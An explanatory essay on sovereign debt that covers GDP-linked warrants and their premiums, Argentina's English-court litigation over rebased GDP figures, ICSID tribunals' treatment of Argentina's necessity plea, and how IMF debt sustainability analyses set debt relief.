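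Investors have charged far more for warrants. Costa, Chamon and Ricci found that Argentina's warrants carried a premium of about 1,200 basis points on top of the premium for default risk, and that this fell to about 600 by 2007. They attributed the extra premium to the warrants' novelty, which should wear off. But Igan, Kim and Levy later found that it stayed high for 15 years, and that Greek and Ukrainian warrants also carried large premiums.

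The market for these securities is also thin. *The Role of State-Contingent Debt Instruments in Sovereign Debt Restructurings* (Cohen, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices can reach 25% of the value of a cheap warrant. Many bond funds measure their performance against indexes that include only large, simple bonds, so their managers have little reason to buy anything else. The remaining buyers are hedge funds and other specialists, which demand higher returns. The Bretton Woods Committee's *State-Contingent Debt Instruments* (2024) recommends building the formula into an ordinary bond instead of issuing a separate warrant, to make the security easier to trade and more likely to qualify for an index.

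Investors may also distrust the government's GDP figures, and Borensztein and Mauro (2004) list the difficulty of verifying them among the main obstacles. Roch and Roldán doubt that this explains the high premiums. Governments also publish the inflation figures behind inflation-linked bonds, which many countries sell at reasonable prices. Greece's warrants sold at a deep discount even though European institutions and the IMF were watching its accounts. These comparisons suggest that reliable statistics alone would not make warrants popular, though distrust could still matter in countries with less oversight.

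Investors also worry that a government will sell GDP-linked bonds when it privately expects a slump, or will do less to promote growth once its creditors share the losses. The second worry is moral hazard again, and a government can reduce it by keeping most of its debt in ordinary bonds.

Finally, politicians have little to gain from issuing these bonds. A finance minister who does so starts paying the premium immediately, but the slump may not come until a successor is in office. If a boom comes first, the minister must pay creditors more just when voters expect higher spending. The IMF suggests leaving the decision to independent debt managers, who have longer time horizons.

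### When lenders distrust their own forecasts

Roch and Roldán attribute much of the high premium to the threshold in the warrants. In their model, lenders have a forecast of the economy but fear it is wrong. Pouzo and Presno (2015), in *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia*, had already used such lenders to explain why ordinary Argentine bonds paid so much interest even though defaults were fairly infrequent.

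Such lenders protect themselves by giving extra weight to the outcomes that would hurt them most:

weight on an outcome = forecast probability × exp(−θ × payoff) ÷ average of exp(−θ × payoff)

The number θ measures their distrust. At zero, they use the forecast as it stands.

Suppose an economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. One bond pays 0.9 if it is weak and 1.1 if it is strong, while another pays nothing if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. Both pay 1 on average, so lenders who trusted the forecast and cared only about average returns would value them equally. Lenders who distrust it, with θ at 0.5, act as if the chance of a weak economy were 52% for the first bond and 73% for the second, so they value the first at 0.995 and the second at 0.54. A mistaken forecast costs lenders little if payments change gradually, but it can cost them a lot if the bond pays all or nothing.

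Roch and Roldán use a model fitted to Argentina to compare governments that issue only one type of debt. The threshold bond pays nothing when income is below average. The last column measures the country's gain or loss as a permanent change in consumption.

| Type of debt | Interest above the safe rate | Chance of default per year | Effect on the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.4% | 3.2% | — |
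| Threshold | 16.4% | 0.01% | −1.1% |
| Gradual, no threshold | 7.5% | 2.7% | +0.15% |
| Best design | 5.9% | 1.9% | +0.47% |

The threshold bond almost eliminates default, but it nearly doubles the extra interest lenders charge above the safe rate and leaves the country worse off. If lenders trusted their forecasts, the same bond would leave the country 0.94% better off. The best design also has a threshold, but payments stop only when income is about 12% below average.

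The lenders' fears are reasonable by the model's own test. Under the threshold bond, someone using about nine years of data to tell the lenders' pessimistic view of the economy from the original forecast would be wrong 31% of the time. The model may still exaggerate the harm from real warrants, because governments issue them alongside ordinary bonds, while all the debt in the model consists of threshold bonds.

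### A French bond from 1956

Most evidence on actual premiums comes from countries that had recently restructured their debts. Mitchener and Pina (2026), in *The State-Contingent Debt Premium*, found a better comparison in France, which issued two similar 15-year bonds within weeks of each other in 1956. One paid a fixed 5.5%. The other paid, for each 100 francs,

interest = 5 + 0.05 × (last year's industrial production index − 119)

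with a minimum of 5 francs. The index had stood at 119 in 1955. The finance minister, Paul Ramadier, called the buyers "shareholders whose dividend varies according to the national income." The indexed bond made up 19% of the state's borrowing that year, and investors already knew the idea, since more than half of outstanding French corporate bonds had variable returns.

The French Treasury expected industrial production to grow by about 5% a year. On that forecast, the indexed bond would yield 77 basis points more than the ordinary one. Industry grew faster, and investors who bought at issue and held the bond earned an extra 146 basis points. As growth continued, the price of the indexed bond rose, and by 1964 the extra yield for new buyers had fallen to about zero.

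In May and June 1968, a general strike of about 9 million workers unexpectedly cut production. The price of the indexed bond fell while the ordinary bond's did not. The premium jumped from about zero to about 150 basis points and was close to zero again by 1970.

The premium jumped even though the bond's payments hardly fell. The production index for 1968 was 248, against an official forecast of 259, so the formula gives interest of 11.45 francs instead of 12, a cut of less than 5%. Mitchener and Pina report a cut of 8%, from 7.01 francs to 6.45, but those figures match only the variable part of the interest, which excludes the fixed 5 francs.

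The premium doesn't fit the diversification argument well either. Mitchener and Pina find that the difference in returns between the two bonds had essentially no relationship with the French stock market, so ordinary market risk can't explain why the indexed bond paid more. Distrust of forecasts explains part of the pattern. In normal times the premium was higher when output was above trend, which Igan and coauthors consider a sign of such distrust. But if distrust were the whole explanation, the premium should have fallen after the strikes, and instead it rose sharply. Mitchener and Pina suggest that investors' ordinary dislike of risk matters more after a large shock.

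The 77-basis-point premium at issuance should be interpreted cautiously. The Treasury sold both bonds at a fixed price instead of at auction, so the figure partly reflects the terms it chose to offer. The figure also depends on the Treasury's growth forecast, and investors who expected slower growth would have seen a smaller premium.

### Would a country in distress pay more?

A riskier country would probably have to pay a higher premium than France did. The French bond's premium averaged 185 basis points over its first five years. Mitchener and Pina compare this with estimates for the first five years of warrants from countries that had restructured: 1,250 for Argentina, 425 for Greece and 665 for Ukraine. Those countries were much riskier than France, but their warrants also used thresholds, and many of the buyers may have been specialists in distressed debt. The comparison therefore can't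 separate the effect of distress from the effect of the design.

In Roch and Roldán's model of Argentina, ordinary bonds pay 842 basis points above the safe rate. A small issue of gradually indexed bonds would pay 845, and a small issue of threshold bonds would pay 947. By this estimate, even a risky country could add some indexing cheaply if payments changed gradually, but no distressed government has tested this with a large issue.

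The French bond also gave the state very little protection. Its interest could never fall more than half a franc below that of the ordinary bond, and after the strikes the state was still paying more than twice as much on it. Investors would probably demand higher interest on a bond that could cause them serious losses, especially if they thought a slump was likely.

The jump in 1968 lowered the resale price of bonds that investors already held, but it didn't raise what France owed on them. A government can therefore lock in a lower premium by issuing long-term indexed bonds in calm years instead of waiting for a crisis. A government already in default can still introduce indexing through a restructuring. Cohen and colleagues note that creditors can then agree to put the same terms into all the restructured debt, so no bondholder is left with an older bond that lacks them.

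## What happens when the debtor controls the statistics?

A bond that pays according to GDP spares lenders from judging a plea of hardship, but the government that owes the money is usually the one measuring GDP. In December 2014 Argentina announced that it owed nothing for 2013 on its GDP warrants, nine months after its statisticians had changed how they measured output. Four investment firms, led by Palladian Partners, sued in London over the warrants issued in euros, which fall under English law.

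Picken (2023), the trial judge in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, found for the investors. Argentina appealed and lost. Popplewell (2024) gave the Court of Appeal's reasons in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* and put the award at about €1.3 billion, due to all holders of the euro warrants.

### When the warrants pay

Argentina offered the warrants in its 2005 debt exchange and again in 2010. In the talks before the first exchange, the economy ministry forecast long-run growth of 3% a year. Some creditors expected 4.5% or 5% and thought Argentina could afford to pay them more. The government hoped the warrants would bridge this gap.

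The contract contains a table with a base-case level of real GDP for each year from 2005 to 2034, in pesos of 1993. Argentina owes a payment for a given year only if

- real GDP is above that year's base-case level,
- real GDP grew faster than the base case did, and
- total payments, including the new one, don't exceed 48% of the notional amount, which is the face value used to calculate what each holder receives.

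Early drafts had only the first condition. The government added the second because output could exceed the table's figure even in a year of weak growth.

When all three conditions hold, the holders share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeds the base case, measured in current prices. Growth therefore determines whether Argentina pays, and the level of output determines how much. In 2013, by the measure the court accepted, the excess was about 24% of GDP, and 5% of that is about 1.2% of GDP. A tiny change in measured growth could decide whether holders received their share of this sum or nothing.

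Argentina paid about $10 billion on the warrants, according to Picken. It paid nothing for 2009 and 2012, when both sides agree that growth was only 0.85% and 1.9%. The formula worked as intended in those years by excusing payment without a default.

### Why a new base year changes the growth rate

Statisticians can keep inflation from counting as growth by valuing each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, but the measured growth rate then depends on which base year they choose. Suppose a country produces 100 sacks of wheat every year, and its phone production rises from 10 to 15. If a phone cost 10 in the base year and a sack of wheat cost 1, output rises from 200 to 250, or 25%. If statisticians switch to a later base year in which a phone cost 2 and a sack of wheat still cost 1, output rises from 120 to 130, or about 8%.

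Replacing the base year is called rebasing. Statisticians usually also add new products, use better surveys and update their methods when they rebase. International standards recommend rebasing every five to ten years. Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, which sits under the economy ministry, used 1993 as its base year until March 2014, then switched to 2004.

Experts on both sides of the case agreed that wider coverage and new methods raised measured GDP by about 27%, apart from inflation. Without some adjustment to the table, this could have triggered payments that actual growth didn't justify. The base-case level for 2013 was about 373 billion pesos. Output of 360 billion would fall short of it, but the 27% increase in measured GDP would lift the figure to 457 billion even if production had not changed.

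The switch would also have cut measured growth for 2008 from 6.76% at 1993 prices to 3.10% at 2004 prices. The table implies base-case growth of 3.30% for that year, so 2008 passed the growth test at 1993 prices but would have failed it at 2004 prices if the target had stayed the same.

Rebasing doesn't always favor the debtor. Growth in 1958 was 2.68% at 1950 prices but 6.10% at 1960 prices. Popplewell points out that no single true GDP figure exists, because every published figure is an estimate that depends on choices about what to count and how to value it.

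### One clause and two ways to read it

The contract allowed for rebasing. If INDEC stopped using 1993 prices, the parties would adjust the table as follows:

adjusted base case = base case × (GDP at new prices ÷ GDP at 1993 prices)

The dispute was over which year's GDP belongs in the fraction.

The investors said that it was the GDP of the year in question, so the fraction had to be recalculated every year. GDP at new prices then appears on both sides of the test and cancels out. The condition

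GDP at new prices > base case × (GDP at new prices ÷ GDP at 1993 prices)

is the same as

GDP at 1993 prices > base case

The growth test simplifies in the same way. On this reading, the warrants pay in exactly the years they would have if INDEC had never rebased, and Argentina must keep calculating GDP at 1993 prices for as long as the warrants last.

Argentina said that the fraction used GDP for 2012, the last full year INDEC had published at 1993 prices, and that the adjustment happened only once for each rebasing. Every level in the table would rise by the same proportion, so the growth targets would remain 3.22% for 2013 and 3% from 2015.

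INDEC's figures at 2004 prices showed growth of 2.93% for 2013. It never published a full-year figure at 1993 prices. According to Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), a later filing in the same case, the court arrived at one by combining INDEC's figures for the first three quarters with a monthly index of economic activity for the fourth. The result was 491.3 billion pesos, up 4.9% from 468.3 billion in 2012.

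| Reading of the clause | Prices used | Growth in 2013 | Growth required | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors', simplified | 1993 | 4.9% | 3.22% | Yes |
| Investors', as written | 2004 | 2.93% | about 1.3% | Yes |
| Argentina's | 2004 | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |

The 1.3% comes from scaling the original target by the ratio of the two growth figures (1.0322 × 1.0293 ÷ 1.0491 = 1.0127). Both sides agreed that output was above the base-case level, so on Argentina's reading, missing the growth target by 0.29 percentage points was enough to cancel the whole payment.

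### Argentina's case for a newer base year

Old base years do become misleading, and Argentina built much of its argument on this. Under the investors' reading, payments for 2034 would depend on a base year more than 40 years old, but Argentina would have to pay them from taxes on the economy it had by then. The experts agreed that no statistics office had ever kept up an abandoned series in this way. Under Argentina's reading, everyone would also know the growth target in advance, except in a year when INDEC rebased.

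Eduardo Borensztein, an expert for Argentina who with Mauro had made the case for GDP-indexed bonds in 2004, showed that the investors' reading could require a payment in a recession. If output fell 10% at 2004 prices but rose 3.3% at 1993 prices, the adjusted target would be a fall of 10.1%, and a 10% fall would meet it. Willem Buiter, an expert for the investors, accepted the arithmetic but called the figures extreme. The two measures of growth would have to differ by 13.3 percentage points, and the largest gap in records going back to 1950 was about 3.5 points.

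The parties hadn't written Argentina's version into the clause, though Popplewell accepted that they could sensibly have chosen it and that it might have been better in some respects. The clause refers to GDP for "such Reference Year", which naturally means the year under test, and it never mentions 2012. It also fixes the denominator at 1993 prices, however many times INDEC rebases. After a second rebasing, Argentina's version would require replacing those words with a reference to 2004 prices.

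English courts can correct an obvious mistake in a contract if the remedy is also obvious. Here the clause as the investors read it wasn't absurd enough to count as a mistake. The US Council of Economic Advisers had suggested in 2004 that governments could keep an old series going until their GDP-linked contracts expired. Borensztein and Mauro had proposed ignoring revisions made after a set date. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the 2005 restructuring as finance secretary, had also publicly read the clause as the investors did. In 2014 he put the adjusted growth target at about 1.38% and said the warrants should pay.

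Anyone drafting the clause from scratch would have had to choose between two imperfect measures. A recent base year gives a better idea of what a government can afford than an old one does, but the government decides when to adopt it. Neither side can change an old base year after the contract is signed, so lenders who fear strategic default have good reason to prefer it.

### Revision, timing and falsification

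Updating the statistics was legitimate and overdue. By 2013 the base year was 20 years old, and Argentina's economy had changed much since its currency peg to the dollar collapsed. INDEC had begun collecting data for a new base year in 2004, but processing the economic census took until the end of 2008. International standards then changed and the household survey went out of date, so INDEC had to repeat it. The new results arrived at the end of 2013.

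The timing of the switch from 1993 prices is harder to judge. INDEC had already published GDP on that basis for the first three quarters of 2013 and had the data to do the same for the fourth. Popplewell notes that if it had finished the year on the old basis and switched in 2014, Argentina would have owed the payment for 2013. The economy ministry had set money aside for a payment when it prepared the 2014 debt budget.

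Argentina had an innocent explanation. The IMF was pressing it to publish rebased figures by the end of March 2014, and INDEC released them on March 27. The deadline explains the timing of the new figures, but Argentina itself had proposed the date, and INDEC could have met it and still published the last quarter at 1993 prices. But statistics offices normally drop an old series once they adopt a new one, so INDEC's decision to do so is weak evidence of a scheme.

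This kind of opportunism may not break any rule. Argentina accepted that the contract barred it from using its powers for improper purposes or in an arbitrary or irrational way. Popplewell replied that this limit would reduce the danger of opportunism but not remove it, because a government could still choose whichever of two acceptable dates cost it less. Investors could reasonably have wanted a contract in which the date didn't matter, and this counted in favor of their reading.

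The investors also alleged, as a fallback in case they lost on the wording, that Argentina had acted in bad faith in producing the GDP data it released in March 2014. Picken heard evidence on this but declined to decide it, because the wording had already settled the case and he thought it undesirable to rule unnecessarily on such a serious charge against a sovereign state. The Court of Appeal didn't consider the charge either, so the judgments leave open whether Argentina knowingly reported false figures for 2013.

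### The IMF's censure of Argentina

Argentina's statistics already had a poor reputation. The IMF considered Argentina to be breaching its duties as a member by reporting inaccurate data on consumer prices and GDP. From June 2011 the IMF issued a series of reports demanding corrections, including a move to a 2004 base year. It issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012 and a declaration of censure on February 1, 2013. Argentina risked losing the right to borrow from the IMF's general resources if it didn't comply.

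This history gave investors good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that Argentina manipulated GDP to avoid paying on the warrants. The IMF's main complaint about GDP was that an outdated method made it too high, and private analysts' estimates were much lower than INDEC's. Overstated GDP would tend to make the warrants pay too much, and the correction the IMF demanded helped eliminate the payment for 2013.

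A false inflation figure can have a similar effect. Suppose the value of output in current prices rises 20% and true inflation is 15%, so real growth is about 4.3%. If the government reports inflation of 10% and uses that figure to calculate real GDP, growth appears to be about 9.1%. The government would save money on any bonds linked to consumer prices, but it could owe more on its GDP warrants. To judge whether a debtor has an incentive to misreport, investors therefore have to look at everything it owes.

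### A second dispute over the old prices

The court's order of June 2023 required Argentina to pay for 2013 and to publish GDP at 1993 prices for every later year, using a method as close as possible to the one INDEC used from 2006 to 2012. INDEC published figures for 2014 to 2022 in July 2024, for 2023 that November and for 2024 in October 2025. By these figures, Argentina owes nothing for any of those years. Growth was high enough in 2021 and 2022, but output was below the base-case level.

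Palladian Partners returned to court in March 2026, arguing that the new series breaks the order. The series puts 2013 GDP at 429.2 billion pesos, about 12.6% less than the 491.3 billion the court had found. Compared with INDEC's original figure for 2012, this implies that the economy shrank by 8.35% in 2013, which Argentina has never claimed. If INDEC's original figures for the first three quarters are right, it also implies that fourth-quarter output fell by 48.6% from a year earlier. The lower starting point also reduces GDP in every later year of the series, making the level condition harder to meet.

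The filing presents only the investors' side, but it does report Argentina's explanation that there had been public concern that the old method overstated growth, and that the new method was the most accurate available. Argentina refused to hand over the working files. The new figures may well describe the economy better, and the IMF had also thought the old ones too high. But the order called for the old method, and correcting its flaws now would give Argentina much of what it failed to win at trial.

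The investors estimate that Argentina owes payments for at least 2017, 2021 and 2022. They start from the court's figure for 2013 and apply INDEC's new growth rates, which puts output above the base case in all three years. Their case for 2017 is weaker because growth in INDEC's own series falls just short of the target that year, so they rely on a private index produced by an economist who had testified for them at trial. The investors' law firm, Quinn Emanuel, values the new claim at €1.58 billion including interest in its *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) and says expert evidence will be needed to settle the amount.

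The investors had won the dispute over the wording, but they still depended on Argentina for the statistics. Even if a court orders a debtor to publish a statistic, it can't easily check whether the figure is right without the underlying data.

### Collecting the money

The judgment for 2013 is final, but most of the debt remains unpaid. The investors say holders have received €313.9 million, which came from a bank guarantee that Argentina provided during its appeal. About €1.54 billion was still outstanding on June 30, 2025, and interest continues to accrue.

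In April 2025 the IMF added the judgment to its count of Argentina's public debt and reported that the two sides were negotiating a repayment schedule. Quinn Emanuel's *Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2025), however, reports that Argentina had acknowledged the debt but made no offer to repay it. Campos reported for Reuters that holders had also asked US courts to recognize the English judgments. Recognition would be a step toward collecting from Argentine assets in the United States.

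Holders of warrants governed by New York law are pursuing separate claims under substantially the same payment terms. In 2024, a judge dismissed a suit by Aurelius Capital Management and other hedge funds because they hadn't met the contract's conditions for suing. Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025) reports that the trustee, which acts for all holders, could go ahead with a claim for at least $5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that the funds sued again in January 2026, saying they had now met the conditions.

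In June 2026 Argentina approved a settlement with Bainbridge and Attestor, two funds with claims left over from its 2001 default. Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* that the IMF had described the settlement as a step to take before talks on the London judgment resumed. But Lippo (2026) found in *La deuda que quedó afuera del programa financiero* that the financing plan Argentina presented in July left out one controversial item, apparently the warrants.

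The economy minister, Luis Caputo, had called the case a legal problem, not a financing one. The analyst Sebastián Maril disagreed in an interview published by Noticias y Protagonistas (*Sebastián Maril*, 2026), saying that a judgment becomes a debt once no appeal is possible. He expected Argentina to borrow at least part of the money to pay it.

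## Who decides whether a plea of hardship is justified?

The English judges in the GDP warrant case had to interpret a formula, not decide whether Argentina could afford to pay. Most debts contain no such formula, so when a government pleads hardship, someone has to judge whether the hardship is real and how much relief it justifies. International tribunals, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and domestic courts have all done this. The auditor in the loan example was useful despite frequent mistakes, as long as neither side controlled the verdict, and these institutions can be measured against that standard.

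### The test for necessity

A government that breaks a treaty can plead necessity. The usual test is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The plea fails unless the government meets every condition:

- It acted to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- Its act was the only way to protect that interest.
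- The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
- The government did not contribute to the emergency.

The "only way" condition is strict, so a government that had another lawful option can't plead necessity, even if that option would have cost more. A government that contributed to the emergency is barred from the plea only if its contribution was substantial. Under Article 27, a successful plea suspends the obligation only while the emergency lasts. The article leaves open whether the government must compensate those who lost money in the meantime.

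Debtors have pleaded hardship for more than a century. The Ottoman Empire blamed its financial troubles for its late payment of a debt to Russia. In 1912 a tribunal accepted that a state need not destroy itself to meet an obligation, but found that the debt of 6 million francs was too small to endanger the empire.

Article 25 covers obligations under international law, but most foreign bonds are private contracts under New York or English law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2007, in litigation over Argentine bonds, that no general rule of international law lets a state refuse to pay private creditors by pleading necessity. Argentina's 2001–02 crisis came before international tribunals mainly because foreign investors had separate rights under investment treaties.

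### The gas companies' claims

In January 2002 an emergency law in Argentina ended the one-for-one link between the peso and the dollar. It also stopped gas companies from setting their charges in dollars and raising them in line with US prices. American investors in those companies sued under a 1991 treaty between Argentina and the United States. Article XI allows a government to take measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect its essential security interests. The cases went to panels of three arbitrators at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

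In the *CMS Argentina Award* (2005), the tribunal ruled for CMS Gas Transmission, a shareholder in a pipeline company. It agreed that the crisis was severe but found that it fell short of total economic and social collapse. Economists disagreed about whether Argentina could have adopted the dollar outright or subsidized the worst-affected people and industries. The tribunal declined to say which policy was best, but concluded that Argentina had had more than one option and so failed the "only way" test. It traced the crisis to an earlier one in the 1980s and to government policies of the 1990s, and found that Argentina's policies had contributed substantially to it.

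Few economic crises could pass that test, because economists can nearly always name another policy. The tribunal added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. The award came to $133.2 million (Kurtz, 2007, *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions*).

LG&E, an American energy company, complained under the same treaty about the same changes to gas charges, and a different tribunal largely excused Argentina in October 2006. The decision, published by ICSID, describes unemployment of almost 25%, deadly riots, and a quarter of the population unable to afford enough food. The tribunal thought an economic crisis could be as serious as a military invasion. It accepted that Argentina had several ways to respond, but held that the country needed an across-the-board response and had no time to assess thousands of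 utility contracts one by one.

The two tribunals also treated Argentina's responsibility for the crisis differently. In LG&E, the arbitrators said the investors had not proved that Argentina helped cause it. This put the burden of proof on the party that knew less about how the government made its decisions.

LG&E had to bear its losses for almost 17 months, from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003. Argentina's obligations resumed the next day. In its 2007 damages award, the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay for breaches outside that period. The tribunal chose the end date because of the election that brought President Néstor Kirchner to power, although the economy had begun to recover several months earlier.

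### When an excuse expires

The case of Continental Casualty, an American insurer, is closer to an ordinary debt dispute. Its Argentine subsidiary held bank deposits and government securities, so it lost money when Argentina froze deposits, converted dollar claims into pesos and defaulted. In its 2008 award, published by ICSID, the tribunal accepted Argentina's plea of hardship for nearly all of these measures.

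It did so with a looser test taken from world trade law. The tribunal's president, Giorgio Sacerdoti, was also a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Under trade rules, a "necessary" measure doesn't have to be indispensable. Judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure helps to achieve it and how much it harms others. They then ask whether the government had a reasonably available alternative that would have worked as well and departed less from its obligations.

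The tribunal considered the alternatives that Continental proposed. Argentina had already tried voluntary debt exchanges in 2001, without enough effect. Full adoption of the dollar would have needed massive support that the United States was not offering, and no economy of that size had tried it. Argentina could have given up the dollar link years earlier, but by the late 1990s this too would probably have forced losses on creditors.

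The tribunal was interpreting the treaty, so it did not apply Article 25's bar on self-inflicted emergencies. It still considered whether better policies would have made the measures unnecessary. Argentina's exchange-rate policy had failed, but the tribunal judged it by what informed people thought at the time, when the IMF had recommended and financed it and many economists had praised it.

The tribunal in Continental's case against Argentina rejected the country's plea of hardship for one set of securities. In December 2004 Argentina offered to exchange defaulted treasury bills for new securities worth about 30 cents on the dollar, and required holders to give up their other legal rights. Its economy had grown by more than 8% in 2003, and it had already filed papers in the United States to sell up to $12 billion of new debt. The tribunal cited the late date, the low offer and the waiver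 of rights. Investment Treaty News reports that Continental won $2.8 million plus interest and lost all its other claims.

A government may have a good excuse for stopping payment in a crisis but a poor one for the terms it offers three years later. This decision separates the two issues, which studies of default often combine. Argentina's large debt exchange of 2005, which came just after the treasury bill offer, raises the same problem.

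| Issue | CMS, 2005 | LG&E, 2006 | Continental, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad was the crisis? | Severe, but not total collapse | Bad enough to threaten the state's survival | Bad enough, since a state need not wait for collapse |
| Did other options defeat the plea? | Yes | No, a government may choose among responses | Only if reasonably available and as effective |
| Did Argentina cause the crisis? | It contributed substantially | Investors had not proved it | It had made reasonable efforts to avoid it |
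| Period of relief | None | December 2001 to April 2003 | Covered the crisis measures, but not the offer of December 2004 |

Argentina also argued that Article XI let each government decide for itself what was necessary, but all these tribunals rejected that. As the CMS tribunal noted, governments that want this power write it into the treaty. The main world trade agreement, for example, allows a government to take security measures "which it considers necessary." The United States added similar wording to its model investment treaty in 2004. Under such wording, the debtor is the main judge of its own plea, and a tribunal can do little more than check whether it acted in good faith.

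The choice of arbitrators may have mattered as much as the wording. Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired the tribunals that rejected the plea in CMS and in two later cases, brought by Enron and Sempra. But individual arbitrators did not always reach the same answer. Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS tribunal and the LG&E tribunal, which accepted the plea. Albert Jan van den Berg also sat on the LG&E tribunal, and then on the Enron tribunal that rejected the plea in May 2007.

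### Annulment without appeal

A party that loses at ICSID can't appeal. It can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds, such as that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers or failed to give reasons. In September 2007, the committee reviewing the CMS award found that the tribunal had made a manifest error by reading Article 25's strict conditions into Article XI. Article XI is a treaty exception that defines what a government promised, so a government covered by it has not breached the treaty, and Article 25 is relevant only if there is a breach to excuse.

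The committee nevertheless left the ruling on necessity in place. *CMS v. Argentina* (2018), a case summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that an annulment committee has no power to correct even a manifest error of law. The committee struck out only a separate part of the award, and Argentina still owed the full $133.2 million.

Two other committees went further in 2010 and annulled the awards before them. According to a case note by Mahla, the Sempra committee did so because the tribunal had made a fundamental error in identifying and applying the law. It had used Article 25 in place of the treaty's own exception, much as the CMS tribunal had. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* points out that the committees disagreed about their own powers, since the CMS committee's approach would have left both awards standing.

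The Enron committee objected to the tribunal's use of expert evidence. The tribunal had accepted the view that Argentina had other options, relying on the economist Sebastian Edwards, whose later study of haircuts found Argentina's excessive. The committee held that this did not answer the legal questions the tribunal should have decided, such as whether an alternative counts if it would have been less effective. Edwards also testified for Continental, in favor of adopting the dollar. Argentina replied with his May 2001 article, "The false promise of dollarization," and the tribunal in that case found dollarization impractical.

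In 2011 a committee left the Continental award intact. Argentina escaped the Enron and Sempra awards but not the CMS award, although all three tribunals had used much the same reasoning. Claimants who won also waited for payment. Argentina did not settle with CMS's successors, Continental and three other claimants until October 2013, and it paid them mostly in bonds.

### How the IMF turns a forecast into relief

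These rulings came years after the crisis. A government that has just stopped paying needs a much faster answer, and there is no bankruptcy court for governments to give one. The IMF comes closest to being one. It can't cancel debts, but its rules bar it from lending to a country whose debt it considers unsustainable unless the country takes steps to make the debt sustainable. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) notes that its lending policies give debtors and creditors an incentive to restructure.

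The IMF's verdict comes from a debt sustainability analysis. Its staff forecast growth, interest rates, exchange rates and the government's budget, and use them to project the debt. In a simplified version, with r and g again standing for the real interest rate and real growth, each year's debt follows from the last:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) − primary surplus

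The staff compare the result with a target. If the projected debt is too high, they work backward to find how much the country could owe today and still reach the target. The country needs relief on any debt above that amount.

Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and has ten years to bring the debt down to 70%. The real interest rate is 4%.

| Growth | Primary surplus | Debt after ten years without relief | Relief needed now |
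|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% of GDP | 99.6% of GDP | 24.4% of GDP |
| 3% | 2% of GDP | 89.2% of GDP | 17.5% of GDP |
| 4% | 2% of GDP | 80.0% of GDP | 10.0% of GDP |
| 3% | 3% of GDP | 78.8% of GDP | 8.0% of GDP |

A difference of two percentage points in growth changes the relief by more than 14% of GDP. Raising the target from 70% to 80% would also cut the relief in the second row by about half.

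Real analyses use several targets at once. After Sri Lanka defaulted in 2022, its IMF program required it to reduce public debt to below 95% of GDP by 2032. It also had to limit its borrowing needs to an average of 13% of GDP a year in 2027–32, and its payments on foreign-currency debt to 4.5% of GDP in each of those years. These targets determine roughly how much relief creditors must give in total. The debtor and its creditors then negotiate how to divide the losses, and whether to cut the principal, lower the interest or delay repayment.

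### Why both sides dispute the forecasts

Once a restructuring is under way, a government benefits from a gloomy growth forecast, which supports a case for more debt relief. It also has reason to say that voters won't tolerate a larger surplus. Creditors gain from the opposite assumptions. Neither side has to lie, because no one knows what growth will be in ten years, and the largest surplus a government can run is partly a political judgment. Before a default, a government that hopes to avoid restructuring often has the opposite interest, because an optimistic forecast helps it keep borrowing.

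The IMF is more independent of the debtor than a finance ministry is, though it is not neutral between all the parties. It is a creditor itself, and other lenders normally let it be repaid in full. Its own loans become safer when those lenders grant more relief. But an optimistic forecast allows it to lend without demanding a restructuring, which may suit powerful member governments whose banks hold the debt.

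The known errors suggest that optimism has been the greater problem in large rescues. When the IMF first lent to Greece in 2010, it expected output to fall by about 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but output fell by 17%. In 2014 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF's forecasts were generally about as accurate as private ones, but that its short-term forecasts for growth and inflation in large, high-profile lending programs tended to be too optimistic. The staff usually corrected much of this optimism at the first program review.

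Such errors leave too much debt in place. In the example, a forecast of 4% growth would limit the relief to 10% of GDP. If growth were only 3%, the debt would be about 78% of GDP instead of 70% after ten years, and the government might need a second restructuring. A rule designed only to catch debtors who exaggerate their hardship would not detect this mistake.

Creditors and debtors who disagree about a country's economic prospects can also tie payments on the new bonds to its later GDP. Sri Lanka's bondholders thought the IMF's GDP forecasts were too low. In the December 2024 exchange, they accepted bonds that pay more if GDP in 2025–27 exceeds set thresholds and less if it falls below others.

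### What counts as good faith

The IMF may lend to a government in default to private creditors, but only if the government is making a good-faith effort to reach an agreement with them. Without this policy, creditors could block a rescue by refusing every offer. Under guidance from 2002, the government should start talking to creditors early, share relevant, non-confidential information, and let them comment on the restructuring plan before it is final. In complicated cases, the government should normally negotiate with a representative creditor committee if creditors have organized one in good time.

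Good faith doesn't require the two sides to agree. A government can negotiate in good faith even if it could pay more or caused its own crisis, so good faith doesn't show that the default was excusable. Under the policy, the IMF judges how the government behaves toward creditors, and it uses the debt sustainability analysis to estimate what the government can pay. It doesn't have to decide whether the government was to blame.

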